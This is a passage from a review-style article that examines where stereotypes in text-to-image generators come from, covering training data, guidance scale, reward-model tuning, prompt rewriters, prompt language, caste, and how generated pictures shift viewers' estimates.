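Experiments that change only the training data are better evidence of cause. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes one in which the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings. One version learned from the full dataset, and the other from the same data without the images that a filter had flagged as violent or sexual.

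The filter also reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the data showed women more often in sexualised contexts, and that the filter itself may have been biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

OpenAI then gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed most often. A classifier estimated the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered set, and the weight was that probability divided by the probability that it came from the filtered set. A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. After further training on the reweighted data, the filtered model behaved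 much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples that OpenAI had found.

Removing pictures changed the default, and compensating for their removal largely reversed the change, which is strong evidence that the composition of the data affects who appears. The size of the effect is harder to estimate because OpenAI gives no picture counts for "a ceo". If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to only about 48% of their combined total. The shift for "a ceo" was evidently much larger. The filter may have removed an unusually large number of pictures of female executives, or the model may have exaggerated a small change in the data.

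### Generators trained without captions

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models without captions, prompts or guidance. They trained the models on two labelled collections, celebrity faces and clothes, and generated 10,000 pictures at a time. A classifier then labelled both the generated and the real pictures, so that its errors would affect both sets.

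For clear-cut attributes, the frequencies in the generated pictures differed from those in the real ones by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the differences were at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. Some of this larger difference comes from the measurement, because many pictures lie near the classifier's cut-off for these attributes and a slight change in appearance can move many of them across it.

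These results suggest that diffusion training doesn't inherently turn a mild majority into an overwhelming one. But the shifts were larger in a smaller diffusion model and in BigGAN, an older type of generator, so the model's design matters too. An average can also hide large relative changes in rare attributes. A shift of 0.7 percentage points hardly matters for an attribute found in half of the pictures, but it could remove most examples of one found in 1%.

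When a model generates images from a label, its sampling settings also affect how skewed those images are. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that the same trained model could produce images more or less skewed than its training data, depending on those settings.

### Larger collections

If scarcity were the main problem, larger datasets might reduce it. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models of the same design, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en, which is roughly five times larger. They gave the models 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts and eight possible labels, including "human being", "thief" and "criminal".

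With the larger collection, the probability that a large model labelled a man "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In smaller models, the same probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier comparison using the same portraits, reports that the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65 as the data grew.

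More data doesn't guarantee weaker stereotypes. The finding that it makes them worse in large models is less secure, because it rests on a single large design. LAION's developers also used a looser filter for the larger collection, so the two collections differ in more than size. The test limited CLIP to eight labels, most of them insulting, and picking a label is very different from drawing a person. A text-to-image model that uses CLIP as its text encoder could inherit such associations, but Birhane and colleagues didn't test any image generators.

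### From gender to nationality

For gender, there is good experimental evidence that changing the training pictures can change the default. Seshadri and colleagues also showed that prompt wording has a causal effect, by changing the prompts while keeping the model the same. Their explanation for the gap between data and output is well supported for occupations, although they couldn't separate the influence of the text encoder.

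The evidence for nationality is mostly correlational. Wealthy countries have more pictures in the training data, and generated pictures of people from many poorer countries are less varied. Selective captioning could plausibly explain costumes and other visible markers of nationality. Researchers have measured it for gender but have not tested its effect on nationality.

Retraining the same generator on different versions of the data could separate the two explanations. The first version would be the original data. The second would have the same pictures, with the nationality added to every caption where the developers knew it. The third would keep the original captions but drop a random half of the country's pictures. If selective captioning were the main cause, traditional dress would become much less common with the second version and change little with the third. If scarcity were the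 main cause, results from the third should be noticeably worse than from the first. The second version would also have more pictures captioned with the nationality, so a fourth would be needed to rule out an effect of quantity. It would have as many of these pictures as the original, but chosen at random.

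## What sampling, prompt rewriting and prompt language add

Two copies of the same trained model can have different defaults. Developers choose how to sample pictures from a model, many also tune it on human preferences, and commercial services often rewrite the prompt before the model receives it. The defaults can also depend on the language of the prompt. Each of these factors can make the pictures of a group less varied than the training pictures captioned with that group's name.

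### Guidance

With guidance, the network estimates the noise twice at every step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the guided estimate as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right)$$

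Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the program ignores the prompt, and at $w = 1$ it uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1, it pushes the picture further from what an empty prompt would give. Some papers use a scale that is one lower, so their 1 is a 2 here.

In an idealised account, the program then samples each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

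$$p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is how common such a picture is overall and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that it has the caption $c$. At $w = 1$, this is simply the distribution of pictures captioned $c$. Raising $w$ by one multiplies in $p(c \mid x)$ again, which favours pictures that are strong signs of the caption.

Suppose 60% of the pictures captioned with a group's name show a certain hat, and a picture with the hat is nine times as likely to have that caption as a picture without the hat. Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 then multiplies the weight of pictures with the hat by nine relative to the rest.

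| Guidance scale | Hat : no hat | Share with the hat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 : 0.4 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.6 : 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 5.4 : 0.4 | 93% |
| 3 | 48.6 : 0.4 | 99% |

The increase comes from the ratio of nine, so it can happen even when most of the group's pictures don't show the hat. If only 20% did, a scale of 2 would still raise the hat's share to 69%. The share would stay the same at any scale if the hat were equally common in the group's pictures and everyone else's, because the ratio would then be 1. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever sets a group's pictures apart from the rest of the collection, including many stereotypical attributes. A sombrero is rare in pictures without "Mexican" in the caption, so its ratio could be far higher than nine.

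*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) describes the effect slightly differently, as a push towards the majority group that grows with the guidance scale. The two descriptions agree when the majority group also distinguishes the pictures from others, as men probably do in pictures of lawyers.

Real samplers only approximate the formula. At a scale of 8, which Rahman and colleagues use as their reference for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the formula would leave about one picture in seven million without the hat, but real generators are far less uniform. One reason is that the guided estimate matches the sharpened distribution only at each noise level separately, so following these estimates from one level to the next doesn't produce exact samples from the sharpened distribution of finished pictures. The example also treats all pictures with the hat as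 equally strong signs of the caption, which they wouldn't be.

Experimental results match the direction the formula predicts. Roos and colleagues trained small models on datasets with a known skew, such as digits that usually appear on a particular background colour, and faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. They then changed the guidance scale without retraining. At high scales, the usual combinations appeared more often in the models' output than in the training data. At low scales with few sampling steps, they appeared less often.

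The number of sampling steps also affected the share of men. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", it rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The share of men kept rising after an automatic score of picture quality had levelled off. Roos and colleagues suspect that a sampler with few steps makes early numerical errors that happen to lead to rarer pictures. They didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so it is unclear which number of steps comes closest to it.

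Guidance may have little effect on prompts without much skew. In Rahman and colleagues' audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP scored pictures of a lawyer as masculine and pictures of a librarian as feminine across the range of guidance scales, while pictures of a scientist in a laboratory stayed close to an even balance. This fits the formula, since guidance has little to exaggerate when neither sex makes the caption more likely.

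Guidance could also explain part of the loss of variety that Basu and colleagues found when they compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of countries with its training pictures. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that guidance systematically suppresses rarer kinds of picture, which makes pictures from the same prompt more alike. Zhang and colleagues' generators, which had no guidance, stayed much closer to their training data. But those models were also smaller and had no captions, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to guidance. A direct test would be to generate pictures of "a Mexican person" at several guidance scales and count how many include a sombrero.

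### Attributes that form in the first steps

Stereotypical attributes often appear very early in the generation of a picture. Dehdashtian and colleagues tracked them in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which both use flow matching. At each step, these models calculate a velocity, the direction in which to move the unfinished picture. The researchers also calculated the velocity that the model would have used with a prompt describing an attribute, such as a beard, and with a prompt describing its absence. The difference between these two, $\delta A$, is the direction that adds the attribute. Their index is the cosine similarity between this direction and the actual velocity $v_t$:

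$$\text{SPI}(A, t) = \cos(v_t, \delta A)$$

A positive value means that the step adds the attribute, and a negative value means that it removes it.

For "an Iranian person", FLUX.1 added much of the information about beards and traditional clothes in the first step. In one example, the person's age and beard took shape within three steps and their sex at the seventh. After step 20, these attributes hardly changed. Across 100 pictures of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3, the average index for turbans was also high in the early steps. At the first step it varied little between pictures, so nearly all of them started with a similar push toward turbans. It varied somewhat more in the next few steps, which Dehdashtian and colleagues interpret as the model correcting some of what it had added. That would fit their earlier observation that the first estimate can contain a turban that the finished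 picture lacks.

Stereotypes can be expected to form early in sampling, since the model has little besides the prompt to use at first. But other features form early too. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* reports that a prediction made at the first step already captures the overall layout, main colours and placement of objects. A turban is a large shape near the centre of a portrait, so it would probably form early even if the user had asked for one.

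The first sampling step may not be decisive either. In Roos and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, adding fresh noise during sampling changed the skew only at intermediate noise levels. It made almost no difference at the highest levels, where sampling starts. Portraits are much more complex than these digits, so the same timing may not apply to them.

### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, many developers tune a generator to produce pictures that people like. They usually use a reward model, a program that scores new pictures after being trained on people's choices between pictures. If people prefer one kind of picture, or the reward model scores it higher, tuning could make that kind more common even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

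Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested which pictures widely used reward models score highly. They started with pictures of people from various groups, made from neutral prompts. For example, they searched for random noise that produced an Asian woman from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the noise to raise each picture's score, leaving the generator and the prompt unchanged.

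Using a reward model called ImageReward changed 76.1% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people. The figure was 89.2% with another reward model, HPS, and 36.2% with CLIP used as a reward model. Pictures of White people nearly always still showed White people afterwards. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

As a check, the researchers used the same process to lower the score instead of raising it. Asian, Black and Latino people then mostly kept their apparent race. Adjusting the noise therefore doesn't turn people White by itself, and how the reward models score images must cause much of the shift.

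When pictures differed mainly in the person's race and sex, the reward models HPS and ImageReward scored White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". Reward models also tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. A generator tuned on these scores would be rewarded for following occupational stereotypes.

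The direction of these results is more certain than the exact percentages. Abdel Magid and colleagues identified race by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with those of real portraits. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so some of its 89.2% could come from a quirk the two models share. This is less of a concern for the 76.1%.

The researchers also didn't tune a generator. Tuning changes the network itself, and a developer can stop before the pictures change much. The researchers cite earlier reports that tuning a model too hard on a reward can make it produce nearly the same picture from different random starts. They also cite *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, as evidence that the human choices behind HPS and another reward model, PickScore, weren't neutral about gender and race. This evidence makes it likely that preference tuning can narrow the range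 of people who appear, but it doesn't measure whether tuning puts more Iranians in turbans.

### What a rewriter adds to a prompt

Users of a commercial service usually can't turn prompt revision off, and they can see the revised text only through the service's programming interface. In Urman and colleagues' examples, DALL-E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician near the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground, and "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

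To measure how common such additions are, Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a benchmark released in September 2026. They wrote 280 English prompts for everyday subjects, 20 in each of 14 areas such as work, housing and politics. These prompts name no country and serve as the baseline. They then had each prompt translated and added a country, as in the Italian for "a living room in Italy". The baseline and 31 pairings of language and country, across 15 languages, gave 8,960 prompts in total. They collected the revised prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

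Their first measure, the Contextual Markedness Score, compares the revised prompt for a country with the revised prompt for the same subject without one:

$$\text{CMS} = 1 - \cos(e_{\varnothing}, e_c)$$

Here $e_{\varnothing}$ and $e_c$ are the text embeddings of the two revised prompts. If their cosine similarity is 0.75, the score is 0.25. A score near zero means naming the country hardly changed the text.

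The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35 and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and scores for countries in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high. A rewriter therefore treats a prompt that names no country much like an American one, but the scores don't follow a simple division between Global North and Global South.

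Some of this may be due to language. The baseline, American and British prompts were in English, but the Finnish and Egyptian ones weren't. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translated all prompts into English while revising them. GPT Image returned about half of its revised prompts in other languages, and the researchers then translated those. Any change of meaning in translation would raise the score. Germany's low score suggests that translation can't account for most of the pattern.

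### A few words for every subject

A high markedness score can come from appropriate detail, so the second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, tests whether a rewriter uses the same few words for everything. It starts from the words that the rewriter added, leaving out place names. Each word gets a score that is high if the rewriter often adds it for one country and rarely for others. The flattening score is the average of two shares:

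$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{Prevalence} + \text{Spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive, meaning it scores in the top quarter for that system. Spread is the share of prompts to which the rewriter added at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words.

Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored as the most flattened. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image with prompts in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. Only 15–22% of the vocabulary for these countries was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared whatever the subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

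The Swiss and Nordic lead depends on how the two shares are combined. Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both to be high and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance, but an ordinary average doesn't do that. A country with a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 86% scores 0.52, higher than one with 50% on both. The geometric mean, which does penalise imbalance, would give 0.39 for the first country and 0.50 for the second. Spread alone may be the more useful figure, because it directly measures how often a rewriter adds its most common words. Even so, snow and mountains fit into the background of almost any scene, which gives Switzerland an advantage on this measure over a country known for its food.

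The researchers then checked the lists of distinctive words for familiar stereotypes. "Pyramid" was the most distinctive word for Egypt in all three systems, and "sphinx" and "pharaonic" also appeared. Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriters reduce contemporary Egypt to the age of the pharaohs. That is a little too strong for Imagen 4, whose list also included koshary, a popular everyday dish, and felucca, a sailing boat still used on the Nile. Mexico's words included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and Saudi Arabia's included "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. The lists rank words by distinctiveness, so they don't show what share of Egyptian prompts had a pyramid added.

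### Testing whether the rewriter changes the picture

Pictures tended to differ more from the baseline for countries with more heavily marked prompts. This doesn't prove that the rewriter is responsible, because an image model might have drawn the pyramids without it. Urman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with two open image models that have no rewriter, Flux 2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. For the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, they gave each model both the original English prompt and the version produced by GPT Image's rewriter. A vision-language model then described every picture.

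This supports a causal claim because only the text of the prompt changes. The subject, the country, the image model and its settings are the same for both pictures, so any bias in the image model affects both. Both pictures also have the same describer, so its consistent errors should largely cancel out.

The figures below are the percentages of picture descriptions that contain each word.

| Country and word | Flux 2, original prompt | Flux 2, revised prompt | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, revised |
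|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

With each model, 13 words became significantly more common in the pictures from revised prompts, and one or two became rarer. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries with Flux 2, and for all except India with Stable Diffusion XL.

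India is different because the image models produced stereotypes even from the original prompts, including bindis, dhotis (wrapped garments for men) and curry. The rewriter added others, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the floor with coloured powder). Switching off the rewriter would therefore remove only some of the stereotypes from pictures of India. With American prompts, by contrast, the image models produced culturally distinctive content only when the rewriter added it.

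The experiment shows that revised prompts can make pictures more stereotyped. It doesn't show how much the rewriter adds in commercial systems, because the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL and Flux 2 instead of GPT Image's own image model. The revised prompts are also more detailed than the originals, and a person who wrote a paragraph about a British scene might include a red bus too. Comparing the revised prompts with equally long descriptions by local people would show whether the rewriter's text is unusually stereotyped or whether detailed descriptions tend to include such stereotypes whoever writes them.

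It also covers only four English-speaking contexts, none of which was among the most flattened. Urman and colleagues added a smaller test for Switzerland, in which the rewriter introduced lederhosen and fondue, but they haven't tested Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia this way. WORLDVIEW has only one entry for sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon with prompts in French, so it doesn't show how rewriters treat Ethiopia or Nigeria.

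These results affect how to read other audits. No language model revised the prompts for Jha and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, so the stereotypes in them came from the image model and its text encoder. DALL-E 3 revises every prompt, so Alsudais's pictures from it can't show whether the traditional dress came from the rewriter or the image model. The same applies to the people in pictures whose prompts name no country. For the prompt "a family", DALL-E 3's revised text gave the five family members five different ethnic backgrounds.

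### The language of the prompt

Writing the same request in another language can also bring in national imagery. *SoS*, which Holtermann and colleagues published in January 2026, stands for "Surface over Semantics", where the surface is the prompt's language and script and the semantics are its meaning. Given the Finnish translation of "a photo of a German person", a model that follows the meaning should draw a German person, while one that follows the surface may draw a Finnish person or imagery associated with Finland, such as a forest.

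Holtermann and colleagues combined 171 nationalities and similar groups with three phrasings and the words "person", "woman" and "man" to make 1,539 prompts. Native speakers checked or rewrote translations of the prompts into 13 languages besides English. Seven open models then generated one picture for each prompt.

The researchers compare each picture's embedding $e$ with two reference points. $\text{sem}_c$ is the average embedding of all pictures whose prompts named group $c$, in any language, and $\text{sur}_l$ is the average for all prompts in language $l$, whichever group they named. Both averages pool the pictures from all seven models. The score is

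$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{sem}_c, e) - \cos(\text{sur}_l, e)$$

If a picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the German average and 0.65 to the Finnish-language average, its score is −0.05. A negative score means that the picture matches the prompt's language more closely than its meaning.

To check the score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds looked at 450 pictures. For each, they chose the best match from five cultures, including the one in the prompt and one associated with the prompt's language. The score matched their majority choice 74.0% of the time, or 79.1% without the English prompts. When the score indicated that a picture followed the language, it was right 94.8% of the time.

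Six of the seven models had a negative average. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, at −0.048, and Kandinsky 3 was close to zero, at −0.007. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, at +0.05. But even it tended to follow the language for prompts in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't trained it on. This contrast within one model is good evidence that the problem comes largely from languages a model wasn't trained on.

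Zero isn't a neutral point on this scale, though. The German average includes pictures from Finnish and Amharic prompts in which a model may have ignored the word "German", which blurs the average and could lower every score. Six models have "strong" surface tendencies in at least two languages, but "strong" means being in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would qualify however well the models understood their prompts. Comparisons between models and between languages are safer than the claim that most models follow language more than meaning.

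The language of the prompt also affected what the pictures showed. One version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts, although the prompts asked for people of 171 different groups. With Amharic prompts, more than 20% of the descriptions of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures contained words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". AltDiffusion's pictures from Hindi prompts included a sari more than 16% of the time. Some results had no obvious link to a country, such as the butterflies and dreamlike scenes that Kandinsky 3 often produced from prompts in languages it couldn't interpret.

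The text encoder seems to be an important source of the prompt language's effect. Holtermann and colleagues generated pictures from the encoded prompt at different layers of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. Scores from the early layers were mostly only slightly negative, and the effect of the language grew stronger in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages then moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages fell further.

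A plausible explanation is that an encoder can learn to recognize Finnish without learning what the words mean. Finnish captions on the web probably often accompany pictures taken in Finland, so Finnish spelling alone could become associated with snow and pine trees. Consistent with this, earlier work that Holtermann and colleagues cite found that replacing a single letter with a lookalike from another script can add imagery from the culture that uses that script.

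The effect extends beyond portraits. When Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test with houses in seven of the languages, the scores correlated closely with those for people (0.88). The effect may be weaker in current commercial systems, which they didn't test. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translate prompts into English, so their image models never receive the Finnish text. The rewriter does receive it, though, and in Urman and colleagues' results it added snow and pine trees to the English prompts about Finland.

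## When a recognisable depiction becomes a harmful one

Traditional dress in a picture isn't by itself evidence of a harmful stereotype. Many people wear it every day, and many others value it and wear it for festivals or portraits. When Ghosh and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for people from Sudan, it repeatedly drew white robes and turbans. They accept that such clothes are common there for religious reasons and because of the heat, and object only that Sudanese people also wear other things. Removing every robe would also misrepresent Sudan. A critic needs a standard to judge whether a set of pictures has too many robes, and the standards in use can lead to different conclusions.

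### Competing standards

Suppose 30% of the women in a country wear a headscarf, and a developer has to decide how many of 100 pictures of women from there should show one.

If the pictures should match reality, the answer is 30. The best argument for this standard is that a survey could show that a model is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of headscarves. The main objection is that reality includes injustice. Indian society has long confined Dalits, whom it once treated as untouchable, to jobs such as cleaning sewers, and an accurate set of pictures of sewer cleaners would repeat that hierarchy. Real-world rates for clothing are also mostly guesses, including those used in Dehdashtian and colleagues' scores.

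A developer might instead want more variety than the average, with perhaps 50 headscarves, because people usually look at only a few pictures and a small accurate set often includes no minorities. About 14% of Indians are Muslim, so an accurate model asked for four pictures of "an Indian person" would show no Muslims more than half the time. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, call equal representation of groups perhaps the most intuitive target. But extra variety can also misinform people. Fifty headscarves would be too many for this country and far too few for one where nearly all women wear them. The developer also has to choose what to vary, since a model could vary the headgear and still make everyone look poor.

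Another option is to ask women from the country. They can spot errors that outsiders would miss, such as a scarf tied in the style of a neighbouring country. But they may disagree with each other, and those a developer can easily reach may be mostly educated English speakers from cities, with their own stereotypes about villagers.

Finally, the developer could leave the choice to the user. People shown in a wedding invitation and a news article need different clothes, so no single share suits both. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a generator could notify users that models often depict Mexicans in sombreros, and let them choose whether to include any. But many users won't know what is typical, and members of the depicted group have no say in what the user chooses. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that it is unfair to make marginalised users keep correcting their prompts.

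### What people from South Asia objected to

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to judge generated pictures of those countries for *AI's Regimes of Representation*. The participants included 17 academics and nine people in cultural jobs such as museum work. They first met in small groups, one country at a time, to discuss what makes a cultural depiction good or bad, and then suggested prompts. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each through two of four generators. At a second meeting, each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

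Some pictures failed to show the subject at all. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso but not the famous Pakistani painter Sadequain or the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, the pictures left out Heer, the woman, and showed only a man, who a Pakistani participant thought looked like a north Indian monarch.

In other pictures, the models filled in missing details from the wrong culture. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants found that the prompt "South Asian family" produced clothes that looked Indian. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, although the day commemorates protesters who died demanding official status for Bengali. An outsider who can't tell the scripts apart would probably have accepted these pictures.

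Participants also recognised stereotypes, but they rarely objected to tradition. They accepted headscarves in pictures of Eid but objected to Muslim women wearing them in every picture. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, all the men wore shalwar kameez, a long shirt with loose trousers, though Western clothes are also common there. One participant got a dusty street with a few rickshaws for the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", and would have preferred the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, which would have made the picture more distinctively Pakistani.

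Qadri and colleagues describe many of these failures as an outsider's gaze, showing a place as a visitor might see it. An Indian participant compared the pictures to tourists' photos. That would fit training data in which visitors took many of the pictures, as Naggita and colleagues found on Flickr for several African countries. But the outsider can also belong to a more powerful group in the same country. For example, pictures of Indian dancers mostly showed dances associated with upper castes, such as Bharatanatyam, and left out the folk dances of marginalised castes.

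The study wasn't designed to measure how often these failures occur. The researchers chose which pictures to show, and they say their participants may mostly have been upper-class city dwellers. Participants also noticed different things depending on who they were. Only members of an oppressed caste described stereotypes of Dalits in depth, and the Indian groups had less to say about pictures that made all of South Asia look Indian. A panel of Indians with no Dalit members might therefore approve pictures that Dalits would find degrading.

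Not all participants wanted the models to improve. One worried that if a generator could copy kalamkari, a traditional style of decorated cloth, mass-produced imitations could push its makers further into obscurity. Another wondered whether opting out altogether would be better.

### Exoticism and minorities within countries

Ghosh and colleagues use the term exoticism for pictures that exaggerate certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They distinguish it from ordinary stereotyping because it persists when the prompt changes, which makes it similar to stereotypical pull.

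Persistent features are the easiest to judge because the standards tend to lead to the same judgement. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for Americans wearing caps, they got baseball caps, but when they asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, they got feathered headgear. The pictures of Indigenous Americans don't match how they usually dress, lack variety, and don't show what the user asked for.

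The pictures differed in setting as well as clothes. In pictures of parliament, Americans sat in an official chamber, while Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. Australians socialised in an apartment, while Indigenous Australians socialised outdoors on the ground. Indigenous people "at work" handled sticks in rural settings, while other Americans and Australians sat at desks. An average for the United States would hide these differences, since most pictures of "an American" don't show an Indigenous person.

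The researchers found similar patterns for minorities in India. The images showed a Hindu surgeon in a surgical cap, but a Muslim surgeon in a religious skullcap in the operating theatre. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, although India has long had Muslim bowlers who play without one. People from India's Northeast often wore red. Ghosh and colleagues, who all grew up in India, couldn't explain this, though someone from the Northeast might have been able to. They speculate that red may be common in the region's traditional dress.

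These examples come from Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 in spring 2025. For these minorities, the researchers published selected pictures without counts, so the examples show that the failures happen, but not how often.

### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking that has long organised Hindu society, and it also exists in some Muslim and Christian communities in South Asia. Brahmins, traditionally priests, are at the top, and Dalits are outside the four main ranks.

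A test that only uses the prompt "an Indian person" can't detect stereotypes about caste. Suppose half of a model's pictures for that prompt show comfortable homes and half show poor ones. The set looks varied, but the same model might show every Brahmin in a comfortable home and every Dalit in a poor one when the prompt names a caste.

Ghosh and colleagues' pictures follow this pattern. A Brahmin professor was shown in a classroom, and a Dalit professor outdoors with students sitting on the ground. A Brahmin was shown inside a temple and a Dalit outside it, as in the real practice of keeping Dalits out of temples. A Dalit academic in Qadri and colleagues' study saw something similar in pictures of "Daily life of a Dalit person", which showed dirt and hardship but no Dalit celebrations or dances. Pictures like these are also out of date because, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge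 in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* points out, many Dalits are now doctors, civil servants and scholars.

Prompts can also indicate caste through a surname. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) made 1,536 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in December 2025 for *Beyond Categories of Caste*. They used 16 Indian names with upper-caste surnames, lower-caste surnames, surnames found in both groups, or no surname. Each name appeared alone and paired with every other name, in prompts about food, education, work, worship, neighbourhoods and migration.

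One picture showed a woman with an upper-caste name smiling on a clean street lined with flowers. Another showed a man with a lower-caste name standing on a dirty street in worn clothes, holding a broom. A third, also of a person with a lower-caste name, had a banner in the background reading "Bhangi Colony", named after a lower-caste community. Hindu gods often appeared in the background, even when the prompt had nothing to do with religion.

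Singh and colleagues also argue that Gemini imposes a caste hierarchy when the name gives no clear sign of caste. They cite its pictures of people without surnames making pottery or working with fish. The evidence is weaker here, because Gemini put another person without a surname in what looked like a college classroom. Such differences could be chance, since there was only one picture per combination of name and prompt. The researchers interpreted the pictures themselves and report no counts, so the study can't show how strongly caste affects the results.

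In 2025, MIT Technology Review investigated OpenAI's GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora. GPT-5 gave the stereotypical answer for about three-quarters of 105 test sentences, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*. *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think* reports that three of Sora's first ten images for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images from one oddly worded prompt are too few to give a reliable rate.

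The text results could also matter for pictures when a language model revises the prompt. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". A model with that association might add signs of caste when it rewrites a prompt about a cleaner. Urman and colleagues' benchmark for prompt rewriters compares countries, so it wouldn't reveal this.

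Tests that compare nationalities miss disability as well as caste. According to Futurism, Sora showed someone in a wheelchair every time it was asked for "a disabled person".

### Whether the pictures change beliefs

AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether generated pictures affect what people believe about a group. They showed some US residents six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men made by Stable Diffusion XL, and showed others six pictures of Middle Eastern men with varying amounts of facial hair. Both groups then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. A further 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

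People who saw only bearded men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw varied pictures gave lower ones. The same happened with headscarves on Middle Eastern women and with the share of men in jobs such as accountant. Seeing only White people in a profession didn't significantly raise estimates of how many White people work in it. Whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

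This is good evidence that the pictures changed people's answers, but weaker evidence that they changed lasting beliefs. Participants had just described the facial hair in all six pictures, so they may have taken the pictures as a hint about the right number. AlDahoul and colleagues also treat a lower estimate as less biased, but it is more accurate only if people's estimates were already too high.

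An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* avoids part of this problem by testing participants on different faces from those in the AI-generated images. Participants repeatedly saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, and repeated the task. A control group looked at fractals instead of the generated pictures.

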